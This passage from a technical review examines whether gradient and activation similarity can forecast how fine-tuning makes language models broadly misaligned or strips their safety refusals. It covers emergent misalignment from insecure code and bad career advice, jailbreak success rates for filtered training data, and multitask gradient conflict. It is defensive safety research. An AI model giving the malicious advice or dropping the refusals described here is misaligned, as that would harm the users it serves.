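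The theory behind influence functions also fits language models poorly. Koh and Liang assumed a bowl-shaped loss and a model trained to its minimum, whereas language models have many equally good solutions and developers usually stop training early. According to Grosse and colleagues, influence functions in neural networks poorly match the results of retraining. The functions better approximate a smaller change, in which the model learns a little from one example while a penalty keeps its weights and outputs near their current values. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal representations. If emergent misalignment involves such a reorganisation, the curvature correction will not help forecast it.

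### Removing the most influential bad advice

The best evidence that gradients can identify which data causes emergent misalignment comes from *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, by a team at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 unrelated questions were misaligned. They then estimated how much each training example had contributed to the misalignment.

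To represent the behaviour, they sampled ten answers per question from the misaligned model and had another language model grade them. They weighted the gradient of each answer by how far its grade was from the average for that question, so aligned and misaligned answers counted in opposite directions. This cancels much of what all the answers share, such as being in English and giving advice. They scored each training example against the result once with EK-FAC and once with the plain cosine similarity of the gradients.

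The test was to remove a fifth of the data and retrain from scratch, with 12 runs per condition. Removing a random fifth barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth according to EK-FAC lowered it from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Cosine similarity gave nearly as large a gap, so the curvature correction added little here. Scores based on half of the questions worked as well as scores based on all of them, which suggests that the result was not just overfitting to the test questions.

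The scores also predicted misalignment in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers split the data into ten equal groups and trained on each group separately, misalignment generally rose with the group's estimated influence. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points lower. One of the most influential examples advised someone moving into tech to learn outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting, while one of the least influential suggested a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience.

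The researchers compared these scores with WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether text is harmful without using the fine-tuned model. Removing the fifth of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. In a separate test on an equal mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more, which shows that a method can be better at finding the most damaging examples even if it is worse at recognising bad ones.

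Part of the effect may reflect how well the model learns to give bad advice. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad answers about careers, from about 95% to just below 80%. Some of the influential examples may therefore be more effective training data for the narrow task, rather than having a special connection to broad misalignment.

The scores also transfer only partly between models. When the team filtered OLMo's data using scores from Qwen or Llama models, the difference between removing the most influential examples and removing the least influential ones was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. For automotive advice, the rankings from most pairs of models were somewhat similar, with Spearman correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.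 A developer could therefore learn something by scoring the data on a model that has already been trained, but the ranking is unlikely to hold fully for a different model.

### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

Reddy and colleagues tested gradient similarity on the original insecure-code data. They used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on it, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and one on Mistral-Small-24B. They collected clearly misaligned answers from each model, then measured how closely the gradients of those answers matched the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. The insecure examples tended to match better, with an AUC of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral.

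These figures suggest a connection between the code and the misaligned answers, strong for Mistral and weak for Qwen. But the researchers took the gradients from models that were already misaligned. When they repeated the measurement on the same models before the insecure-code training, the AUC fell to 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. Mistral's figure is below 0.5, so a developer who relied on gradient similarity before training would have judged the secure code slightly more dangerous than the insecure code.

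This is a serious problem for using gradients as forecasts. In the terms used earlier, both the EleutherAI scores and the high AUC for Mistral are attribution. They require a model that has already been fine-tuned and, in both experiments, sample answers that show what went wrong. Neither exists before training, and the signal nearly disappeared with the starting model.

The result after training may also be partly an artefact. The misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Training on an example changes its loss and gradient, so some of the difference between the two sets could come from familiarity with the data rather than misalignment. Measurements taken before training don't have this problem, which is another reason to give them more weight.

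Choosing a different model does not clearly solve the problem. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models that had not been fine-tuned on insecure code, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. Using another model's misaligned answers gave mixed results even after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Mistral model separated the two kinds of code well with Qwen's answers (0.832), but the fine-tuned Qwen model ranked them in the wrong order with Mistral's answers (0.247).

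A developer could instead run a short trial fine-tune and take the gradients from the resulting model. Like TracIn, this would use information from later checkpoints, and it would take less compute than a full run. But Reddy and colleagues measured only the start and end of training, so their results don't show how early the signal appears.

### The same code with a different request

The insecure and educational datasets described earlier are a harder test than insecure and secure code, because the assistant's answers are identical. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared their gradients in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct before it was trained on either. He computed gradients on 400 examples from each dataset for one set of weights in the model's last attention layer, about 26 million numbers per example. Gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions,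 while those from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. Giordani concluded that the model treats the two kinds of request as different things to learn.

The comparison suggests that the framing of a request affects the gradient. But the apparent opposition between the datasets is much less informative, because Giordani subtracted the average over all 800 gradients before computing the similarities. With two groups of equal size, this always makes the group averages point in exactly opposite directions, however similar they were before. For example, suppose the averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so training on either dataset would move the weights in almost the same way. Subtracting the overall average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

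In actual training, the shared part remains and affects the model. Giordani calls the evidence suggestive and says that structural differences between the datasets could explain it. He also didn't compare either dataset's gradients with those of harmful answers, so the result could show that the datasets differ but not which of them would make the model misaligned.

Nadaf made this comparison for the first step of training in a smaller starting model. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers only slightly more than the educational version did, and less than ordinary chat data did. The starting model's gradients therefore seem to reflect the framing of the request, but much less than they reflect other differences between datasets. A developer comparing insecure code with ordinary conversations would have wrongly concluded that the conversations were more likely to cause misalignment.

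### Forecasts from a model that is still safe

Defenders of gradient similarity have a better answer for a different side effect, the loss of a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tried to identify which harmless training examples would make Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat less safe. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no harmful answers in their tests. They took the training data from Alpaca and Dolly, two common instruction datasets, and removed openly harmful material.

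They computed the gradients on the safe model, before any fine-tuning. As reference points they used ten harmful requests with harmful answers and the same requests with safe answers. Each training example z received the score

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g(z) is the example's gradient, scaled to remove the effect of its length, and the other two are average gradients for the harmful and safe answers. They used only the first ten tokens of each response, because those usually show whether the model is going to refuse. Without the scaling, the method favoured short responses.

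They then fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-scoring examples from each dataset. After this training, it gave harmful answers to 66.5% of 520 harmful requests with the Alpaca examples and 53.3% with the Dolly examples. With 100 random examples, the rates were 13.0% and 8.2%, and with the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples, the rate was 3.8%. The scores were a forecast because the researchers computed them from the safe model and then tested them by training. The high-scoring examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics problems, which few readers would have suspected.

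He and colleagues had to subtract similarity to the safe answers for their ranking to work. When they used similarity to the harmful answers alone, the 100 highest-scoring Dolly examples led to harmful answers in only 4.9% of cases, compared with 47.9% for the 100 lowest-scoring. A harmful answer and a refusal to the same request share many features, including subject and format, so similarity to the harmful answer alone may mostly reflect those features. Reddy and colleagues used a one-sided score of this kind in their insecure-code test, so a two-sided score might have done better on the starting models. However, Nadaf's comparison did subtract aligned answers, and it still ranked chat data above insecure code.

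The experiment by He and colleagues was also unusually favourable to a first-order forecast, because five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20 take only 25 steps. Longer training gives the gradients more room to change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse (2026)* describes earlier experiments in which models stayed safe for several steps and then failed quickly. A first-order forecast made at the start would predict a steady decline, so it could miss the sudden failure even if the initial direction was right.

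Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, dispute that the choice of examples matters so much. In their experiments, random examples damaged safety about as much as those with the highest or lowest gradient scores. If every subset is about equally harmful, ranking them has little value. As few as 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They conclude that gradients opposed to safety can cause the damage but are not necessary for it.

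Their explanation depends on curvature that appears during training. After safety training, the loss on refusals was fairly flat. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased its curvature in part of the model's last layer by a factor of about 11, compared with 1.2 for the loss on a general-knowledge test. If this is why refusals break down so easily, a measurement on the starting model would miss an important part of the process. The two results may still be compatible. Llama-2-7B-Chat had undergone extensive safety tuning, and its refusals mostly survived training on random examples, so some examples could do more damage than others. In a more fragile model, almost any data may be enough to break down refusals.

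### Filtering a million examples

Reddy and colleagues tested a gradient forecast on a much larger scale, using Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 examples for training a language model to be a general assistant. To reduce the computation, they computed gradients only for the last four blocks of layers and compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 numbers. They also left out the curvature correction because they only needed a ranking. Processing the whole collection took about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

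The gradients came from Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model that had not been through the training in question. The researchers compared each Tulu 3 example with about 43,000 unsafe responses from a public safety dataset and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar. They then trained several larger models on the remaining data, which they called SafeTulu, and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

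| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random fifth removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Fifth removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Fifth removed by the two-sided score of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

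SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. It also did best against a second attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, although the improvements were smaller (3 to 7 percentage points). The models mostly kept their general abilities and did not become consistently more likely to refuse harmless requests.

This is the strongest evidence that gradients can be useful before training. The dataset was large and varied, the score came from an ordinary model, and the result held in three other models from different families. The results for insecure code before training were poor by comparison. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and broad misalignment is more indirect and more specific to each model than the link between ordinary training data and unsafe answers. If so, gradient similarity works best for more direct side effects,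 and emergent misalignment is one of the harder cases to predict.

The comparison also complicates the lesson from He and colleagues, because a one-sided score did better here than their two-sided one. The tasks differed, though, since He and colleagues trained only on the 100 most extreme examples, whereas SafeTulu depends on ranking a large collection well enough to remove a fifth of it.

It is less clear why SafeTulu works. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two parts of Tulu 3 that centre on harmful requests, twice the overall rate, and one of the removed examples was a plain refusal. This suggests that the score partly reflects the subject of a request, not only whether the answer is safe. Removing more data did not always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack succeeded 30.3% of the time after the researchers removed a fifth of the data, but 39.0% after they removed two fifths,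 slightly more than with no filtering. The researchers therefore had to train and test several models to find the best amount to remove. Reddy and colleagues also measured only general safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could forecast a more specific change, such as an increase in sycophancy.

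## What multitask learning research found about conflicting gradients

For years before anyone described emergent misalignment, researchers compared gradients across tasks to find out which tasks one network could learn together. In multitask learning, several tasks usually share most of a network's layers, and each has its own small output layer. If two tasks need similar features, the shared layers get more useful training data than either task would supply alone, and performance on both can improve. But a network that learns several tasks can be worse at one of them than a network that learns only that task. Researchers call this negative transfer.

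Negative transfer is common in language models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, divided the Alpaca instruction dataset into 38 tasks by the verb in the instruction, such as "edit" or "describe". They fine-tuned a 1.1-billion-parameter model on each task alone and on each task combined with another. For 18 of the 38 tasks, training on the task alone worked better.

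An overall score can hide gains and losses that occur together. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (Zhang, Hayes and Kanan, 2021) compared image classifiers trained jointly on two datasets with classifiers trained on one. It defined transfer as the share of the single-dataset network's mistakes that the joint network corrected, and interference as the share of its correct answers that the joint network got wrong. On one dataset, the smallest joint networks did worse overall but still showed some transfer, while the largest did better overall but still showed some interference. Larger networks generally had more transfer and less interference, so joint training on the same pair of datasets can hurt a small network and help a large one.

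Zhang, Hayes and Kanan also compared the activations of networks trained separately on each dataset. Pairs of datasets with more similar activations usually had more transfer, but not always less interference. Activation similarity may therefore be better at forecasting transfer than interference, but the evidence is weak because the study had only three datasets, which make three pairs.

### Gradient cosine as a measure of conflict

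*Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) describes asking an expert as one way to decide which tasks to combine. Another way is to measure how similar the tasks' gradients are. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) studied networks that learn a main task with help from an auxiliary task, whose own results don't matter. Their rule adds the auxiliary gradient to a training step only if its cosine similarity with the main gradient is zero or positive. Otherwise, the rule updates the shared weights using only the main gradient.

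"Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity" illustrates the rule with a network that has a single weight θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20 the gradients are −60 and −40, so the cosine is 1 and a step on either task helps both. At θ = 5 the gradients are −10 and 10, so the cosine is −1 and a step on the auxiliary task makes the main task worse. Only the weight differs between the two cases, so a gradient cosine describes two tasks at one point in training and can have the opposite sign later.

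Du and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of image classes. The main task was to recognise one class, and the auxiliary task was to recognise the other. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as Siberian huskies and malamutes, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. For dissimilar pairs, ordinary joint training did worse throughout than training on the main task alone. The rule eventually removed this disadvantage, but only began to help at around step 15,000. Du and colleagues suggest that the cosine is noisy, and warn that a negative value at one step does not prove that the auxiliary task will slow learning overall.

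Gradient surgery, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), is for cases where every task matters. When the gradients of tasks A and B have a negative cosine, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

and likewise for g_B. Suppose g_A is (3, 1) and g_B is (−1, 1), so their dot product is −2. Without surgery, the combined gradient is (2, 2). Its dot product with g_A is 8 and with g_B is 0, so a small step improves task A and leaves task B unchanged. Surgery turns g_A into (2, 2) and g_B into (−0.4, 1.2), which add up to (1.6, 3.2). The dot product with g_A is still 8, but the one with g_B is now 1.6, so the step improves both tasks.

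Yu and colleagues reported that surgery substantially improved learning. However, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that the proof that surgery converges covers only two tasks and assumes convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which neural networks do not have. With more tasks, surgery works well only if it handles them in random order. According to the paper, this suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

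Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, used a more direct measure to decide which tasks to train together. They take a training step on task A alone and check what happens to the loss on task B:

affinity of A for B = 1 − L_B(after the step) / L_B(before the step)

If the loss on B falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the affinity is 0.05. The researchers average this over training and then group the tasks with the highest averages. They found this effective, although *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* notes that the method had covered only a few tasks.

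For a small step, the derivation in the previous section gives the affinity of A for B as roughly a rescaled dot product, η g_A · g_B / L_B. The affinity of B for A has the same numerator, so with small steps the two affinities can differ in size but must have the same sign. If training on A improves B while training on B damages A, a single comparison of gradients at the start cannot forecast both effects.

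### Whether the tasks must share training examples

In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue that two tasks must share training examples for their gradients to show how the tasks are related. They studied networks that predict properties of molecules, such as the result of a toxicity test. Laboratories often run different tests on different molecules, so the angle between two tasks' gradients may reflect differences between the molecules rather than the tests.

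For each pair of tasks, Zhang and Cheng compared the gradient cosine with the correlation between the two measured properties. They then reduced the share of molecules that the tasks had in common:

| Molecules in common | Correlation between gradient cosine and measured relationship |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

A curve fitted to these results is steepest at an overlap of 29.7%. Zhang and Cheng recommend an overlap of at least 40%. They say the correlation is consistently above 0.65 in that range, but they report a correlation of 0.53 at 40%.

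They also tested whether the cosine could predict the benefit of joint training. For 66 pairs of toxicity tests, they trained a network on each task alone and on both together, with three runs of each. The cosine correlated at 0.71 with the improvement in AUC. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, while pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. A cut-off at 0.10 would have avoided 77% of the harmful pairs and kept 85% of the helpful ones. This is good evidence that gradients can predict the outcome of joint training. But every task in this dataset covered the same molecules, so the test does not show that the prediction would fail without overlap.

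The theoretical argument for the condition is weaker. Zhang and Cheng reason that gradients from separate examples are independent, given the weights, and so carry no information about how the tasks are related. But if g_A and g_B come from independent samples, then

E[g_A · g_B] = E[g_A] · E[g_B]

where E is the expected value. The right-hand side is the dot product of the two tasks' true average gradients, which is what the researcher wants to know. Independence makes only the sampling noise unrelated, and that noise shrinks as the samples grow. Suppose someone splits a large dataset at random into two halves. The halves share no examples, but their gradients will point in nearly the same direction, which correctly shows that the task is the same.

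Zhang and Cheng calculated the measured relationship from the shared molecules, so it became less reliable as the overlap fell. They attribute about half of the decline in the table to this lower reliability. A set of 21 tests on kinases, a family of enzymes, still had a correlation of 0.67 with an average overlap of only about 20%. Zhang and Cheng explain this by pairs with much higher overlap. They say they have validated the threshold only for molecules.

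Emergent misalignment is an extreme case, because insecure code and questions about marriage have no examples in common. If the condition held for language models, no gradient comparison could forecast such a side effect. But the condition cannot be a general requirement, because He and colleagues forecast the loss of refusals by comparing ordinary instructions with a separate set of harmful requests, and Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3 with unsafe responses from another dataset.

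*Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence against it. The researchers treated 67 points of English grammar as separate tasks, each with 1,000 pairs of almost identical sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. They trained small language models on one task at a time and measured the change in accuracy on the others. In all three model sizes, the gradient cosine between two tasks correlated at about 0.7 with this change. Shared vocabulary could not explain the result, since its correlation with the change was below 0.2 in the largest model.

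These conditions favoured gradient similarity. The models had at most 203 million parameters, and the researchers trained them with plain gradient descent for no more than 20 steps. They also subtracted the gradient for the ungrammatical sentence from the gradient for the grammatical one, and used the result for both training and the comparison. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences share, such as their subject and most of their words.

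Shared examples may therefore be only one way to remove irrelevant differences. If two toxicity tests use the same molecules, the molecules cannot explain a difference between the gradients. He and colleagues' two-sided score subtracts similarity to safe answers for a similar purpose. But Nadaf's results for insecure code showed that subtraction isn't always enough.

### Harm without opposing gradients

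*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025) found clear harm from joint training on tasks whose gradients had a cosine of zero, which should mean that training on one task does not affect the other. Kang trained networks to predict the electrical resistivity of alloys, their hardness, and whether they form a glass-like structure. The data included 52,388 measurements of resistivity but only 800 of hardness. Joint training reduced the share of variation that the network explained (R²) from 0.897 to 0.844 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.694 for hardness. However, the share of glass-forming alloys that the network identified rose from 61.7% to 72.2%.

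Throughout training, the average cosine between the resistivity and hardness gradients was −0.0002, with a spread of about 0.03. The paper's abstract gives angles of 66 to 75 degrees, but these were calculated from idealised formulas for the two properties. Angles below 90 degrees would in any case predict a benefit.

Kang's experiments suggest that data imbalance was the main cause. R² for hardness was 0.668 with the full set of resistivity data and 0.830 when he cut that set to 1,000 samples. It was highest, at 0.866, with 5,000 samples. The cosine between two tasks' gradients cannot reflect this imbalance, because it does not depend on how large the gradients are or how many steps each task contributes. It also describes the loss on the training data, whereas R² measures predictions for new alloys.

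Gradient surgery nevertheless raised R² for hardness from 0.761 to 0.855 in a version with different task weights, while R² for resistivity fell from 0.874 to 0.852. Kang concludes that conflicting gradients had been harming hardness predictions. That could be true if some steps conflicted much more than the average. But at a cosine of −0.03, surgery removes a component only about 3% as long as the gradient, so removing conflict alone seems unlikely to have such a large effect. Another method, which balanced the size of the tasks' gradients and gave more weight to rare values, improved predictions on all three tasks. Fixing the imbalance therefore seems at least as important as removing conflict.

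### Supervised and reinforcement learning across tasks

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic and programming. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on one subject at a time and tested it on all four. The table shows how supervised fine-tuning changed accuracy, in percentage points.

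| Training subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.4 | −6.9 | −16.0 | −2.6 |
| Science | −7.4 | +8.6 | −21.0 | −4.5 |
| Logic | −3.6 | +1.1 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Programming | −2.4 | +3.5 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy in the subject it targeted by 4.0 points and lowered it in the others by 5.1. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in the target subject by 6.8 points and in the others by 2.3. Training on programming improved science by 3.5 points, but training on science reduced programming by 4.5, an asymmetry that a single gradient comparison cannot forecast.

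Zhu and colleagues then compared the total weight changes from the different subjects. After supervised fine-tuning, the changes had an average length of 7.4 and overlapped strongly, with cosines between about 0.1 and 1.0 in absolute value. A few pairs, such as mathematics and programming, pointed in opposing directions. After reinforcement learning, the average length was about 0.03 and the cosines were around 0.00001, so the changes were almost exactly at right angles.

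Their explanation concerns what each kind of training rewards. Supervised fine-tuning makes a fixed answer more probable, so its gradient includes everything about that answer. In the form of reinforcement learning they used, the model writes G answers to the same question, and each answer k receives a weight A_k according to how much better or worse it is than the group's average. If S_k is the gradient of the log-probability of answer k and S̄ is the group's average, the gradient is

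g = (1/G) Σ A_k S_k = (1/G) Σ A_k (S_k − S̄)

The two expressions are equal because the weights A_k add up to zero, so anything all the answers share cancels and only their differences affect training. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected dot product between two tasks' gradients. The bound is the product of the gradients' typical lengths for supervised fine-tuning, and the product of these much smaller differences for reinforcement learning.

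These limits apply to the size of the dot product, but forecasting a side effect requires its sign. Supervised fine-tuning produced many similar weight changes but mostly harmful side effects, even though a large positive dot product should mean that two tasks help each other. Part of the similarity may be drift. Reinforcement learning also produced an exception, in which training on mathematics improved science by 7.6 points although the two subjects' weight changes were nearly at right angles. Zhu and colleagues measured complete weight changes, which may differ from the gradients at the start, but in these experiments a cosine near zero did not rule out a side effect.

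### Forgetting an earlier task

A narrow fine-tune usually follows other training, so its side effects may resemble forgetting more than conflict between tasks learned together. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (Ibrahim, 2026) provides an unusually simple example, using simulated electrical circuits as the networks. Two points in each circuit receive input voltages, the voltage at a third is the output, and training adjusts how easily current flows through each connection.

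In task A, the inputs (1, 0) should produce an output of 1 and the inputs (0, 1) an output of 0. Task B reverses the outputs. In one run, training on A reduced the loss on A to 0.081. Training on B then reduced the loss on B to 0.088 but raised the loss on A to 0.494. The network forgot nothing when the two tasks were identical and their gradients pointed in the same direction, and it forgot the most when the outputs were reversed and the gradients were opposed.

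Ibrahim also replaced task B with tasks that had random target outputs. The cosine between the gradients before the second stage of training had a correlation of −0.691 with forgetting, so tasks with more opposed gradients tended to cause more forgetting. But a simpler measure based only on the task, the target output for (1, 0) minus the target output for (0, 1), predicted forgetting better, with a correlation of −0.935. The simpler measure works because two numbers describe the whole task, which is not true of a set of conversations.

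Longer training also caused much more forgetting. In circuits with 40 points, forgetting rose from 0.205 after 300 steps on each task to 0.779 after 3,000. Penalising changes to the connections reduced forgetting, but only by making the circuit learn task B less well. Gradients at the start of training can show that two tasks conflict, but the amount of damage also depends on how thoroughly the model learns the new task.

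### Estimating the result of a whole fine-tune

Li and colleagues developed a method that uses gradients to estimate where training will end, instead of only its first step. Their aim was to find which combinations of tasks would most improve a target task without fine-tuning a model on each combination. They first train one model on all the tasks together, which gives weights θ*. Near θ*, they approximate the model's output h for an example as

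h(θ) ≈ h(θ*) + ∇h(θ*) · (θ − θ*)

They compute the gradient for every example once and compress it to 100 numbers. For each combination of tasks, they then find the weights that minimise the approximate loss on that combination's data and use them to estimate the loss on the target task. This takes a few seconds and needs no further training of the language model.

The paper's reported error of less than 1% is an average of squared relative errors, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 10%. For Llama-3-8B, the reported values were around 0.0003, so the estimated losses were typically within 2% of the real ones. The worst result, for the much older GPT-2, corresponds to an error of about 9%. In tests on language models, choosing data with these estimates worked about as well as choosing it with full fine-tuning and used less than 0.5% of the computation. It also worked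 better than methods based on gradient or activation similarity.

In the same work, the plain cosine between two tasks' average gradients had a correlation below 0.2 with the loss after fine-tuning on both. This result may somewhat understate the cosine's usefulness, because the final loss also depends on the target task's difficulty. Still, the contrast suggests that gradients can be much more useful when a method accounts for all of training.

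The main obstacle to using this method to forecast side effects is that its first stage requires training a model on all the tasks, because the approximation is accurate near such a model. Someone forecasting emergent misalignment would have to train a trial model on both the narrow data and misaligned answers before making any estimate. The approximation's accuracy is also known for losses on ordinary tasks, not for how often a model gives malicious answers.

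### Losing an ability and learning an unwanted behaviour

Most of these studies measure ability, such as accuracy in recognising images or solving maths problems, which almost any large disturbance to a network's weights can reduce. But a random disturbance is much more likely to make a language model incoherent than to make it give harmful advice, such as poisoning a husband, and the standard test for emergent misalignment excludes incoherent answers. In multitask learning terms, emergent misalignment is closer to positive transfer to a task that nobody wanted the model to learn. The most relevant results are therefore those in which similar gradients predicted improvement, as they did for toxicity tests and English grammar.

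Research on conflicting gradients is more relevant when fine-tuning undoes something the model learned earlier, such as refusing harmful requests. Kang found harm without opposing gradients, which fits Guo and colleagues' conclusion that refusals can break down without gradients opposed to safety. Gradient surgery would have little to remove in such cases.

Timing also limits how well these findings apply to forecasting. Du and colleagues check the cosine at every step, Fifty and colleagues average their measure over training, and Zhang and Cheng average theirs over the last fifth of training. A forecast made before training can use only one measurement. The short trial run suggested earlier might help, since in Zhang and Cheng's experiments the pattern of cosines after one pass through the data correlated at 0.63 with the final pattern.

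Joint training also keeps every task in the data, so later steps can repair damage from earlier ones. Narrow fine-tuning lacks this protection because it leaves the other tasks out. When Zhu and colleagues mixed all four subjects in supervised fine-tuning, accuracy in logic rose from 31% to 34%, but it fell to 9% when they trained on the subjects one after another. A forecast calibrated on joint training will therefore probably underestimate the damage from a narrow fine-tune.

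## How activation and gradient similarity are related mathematically

Activation similarity and gradient similarity are related because the gradient of a weight depends on the activation that the weight multiplies. In a single layer, the similarity of two gradients is exactly the similarity of the activations multiplied by the similarity of the model's errors.

### One layer and one token

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply a vector of input activations u by a matrix W to produce an output z = Wu. The error e at such a layer is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the numbers in z. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only by multiplying u_j and adding the result to z_i, so its slope is e_i u_j. The gradient for the whole layer is therefore the outer product of the error and the input, a matrix that contains every product of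 a number from e and a number from u:

∇_W L = e uᵀ

The dot product of the gradients for two examples then splits into two factors:

∇_W L₁ · ∇_W L₂ = (u₁ · u₂)(e₁ · e₂)

The lengths multiply in the same way, so the gradient cosine is the activation cosine times the error cosine.

Suppose two examples have input activations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8, and the first example's error is (1, 0). The first example's gradient is then a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The table shows what happens with three different errors for the second example.

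| Error for the second example | Rows of its gradient | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.8, −0.6) and (0, 0) | −0.8 |

The activations are equally similar in all three rows. But a small training step on the first example would raise the probability of the second response in the top row, leave it unchanged in the middle row and lower it in the bottom row.

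In the model's last layer, the error is the probability that the model gave to each possible next token, minus 1 for the correct token. If a model can answer only Yes or No and gives each a probability of 0.5, the error is (−0.5, 0.5) when the training answer is Yes and (0.5, −0.5) when it is No. When both answers follow the same prompt, the activations that produce the prediction are identical, because the model has not yet read the answer, so the activation cosine is 1. The gradient cosine is −1 because the two errors are opposite.

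### From one token to a whole network

A language model applies the same weights at every token, so an example's gradient in one layer is the sum of the outer products for all its tokens. The dot product for two examples compares every token s of the first with every token t of the second:

∇_W L₁ · ∇_W L₂ = Σ_s Σ_t (u₁ₛ · u₂ₜ)(e₁ₛ · e₂ₜ)

A pair of tokens contributes much to this sum only if both the activations and the errors match. Averaging over tokens loses the information about which activation occurs with which error. Suppose two examples have two tokens each. In the first example, the activation (1, 0) occurs with the error (1, 0), and the activation (0, 1) with the error (0, 1). In the second example, the errors are swapped. Both examples have an average activation of (0.5, 0.5) and an average error of (0.5, 0.5), but the dot product of their gradients is 0. Trait directions use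 activations averaged over whole responses, so they cannot reflect such differences.

The gradient for the whole network is a list of the gradients for its layers, so the dot product of two network gradients is the sum of the dot products for each layer. To save memory, Reddy and colleagues approximate each layer's compressed gradient as the outer product of two vectors with 32 numbers each, one from the errors and one from the activations, and store only those vectors. To compare two examples, they multiply the similarity of the error vectors by the similarity of the activation vectors in each layer, then add up the results. The gradient score used to filter Tulu 3 therefore includes a measure of activation similarity in every layer it uses.

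Low-rank adapters change the formula only slightly. Training usually starts with A random and B zero, so at first only B has a nonzero gradient. The dot product of two gradients for B is (Au₁ · Au₂)(e₁ · e₂), up to a constant. The activation factor remains, but it compares the activations after A has reduced them to short vectors, for example with 32 entries each.

### From influence to the projection difference

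Kowal and colleagues connect the two measures by simplifying an influence function until it becomes Chen and colleagues' projection difference. They start with the influence of a training example z on how strongly a test prompt activates a trait direction v. In the influence formula given earlier, the behaviour f becomes v · a(test), where a(test) is the activation for the test prompt at the trait direction's layer:

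influence = −∇_θ[v · a(test)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ L(z)

A positive value means that giving z more weight in training would increase the trait's activation. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their general formula but drop it when they introduce the trait direction. The formulas here keep the minus sign because the last step depends on it.

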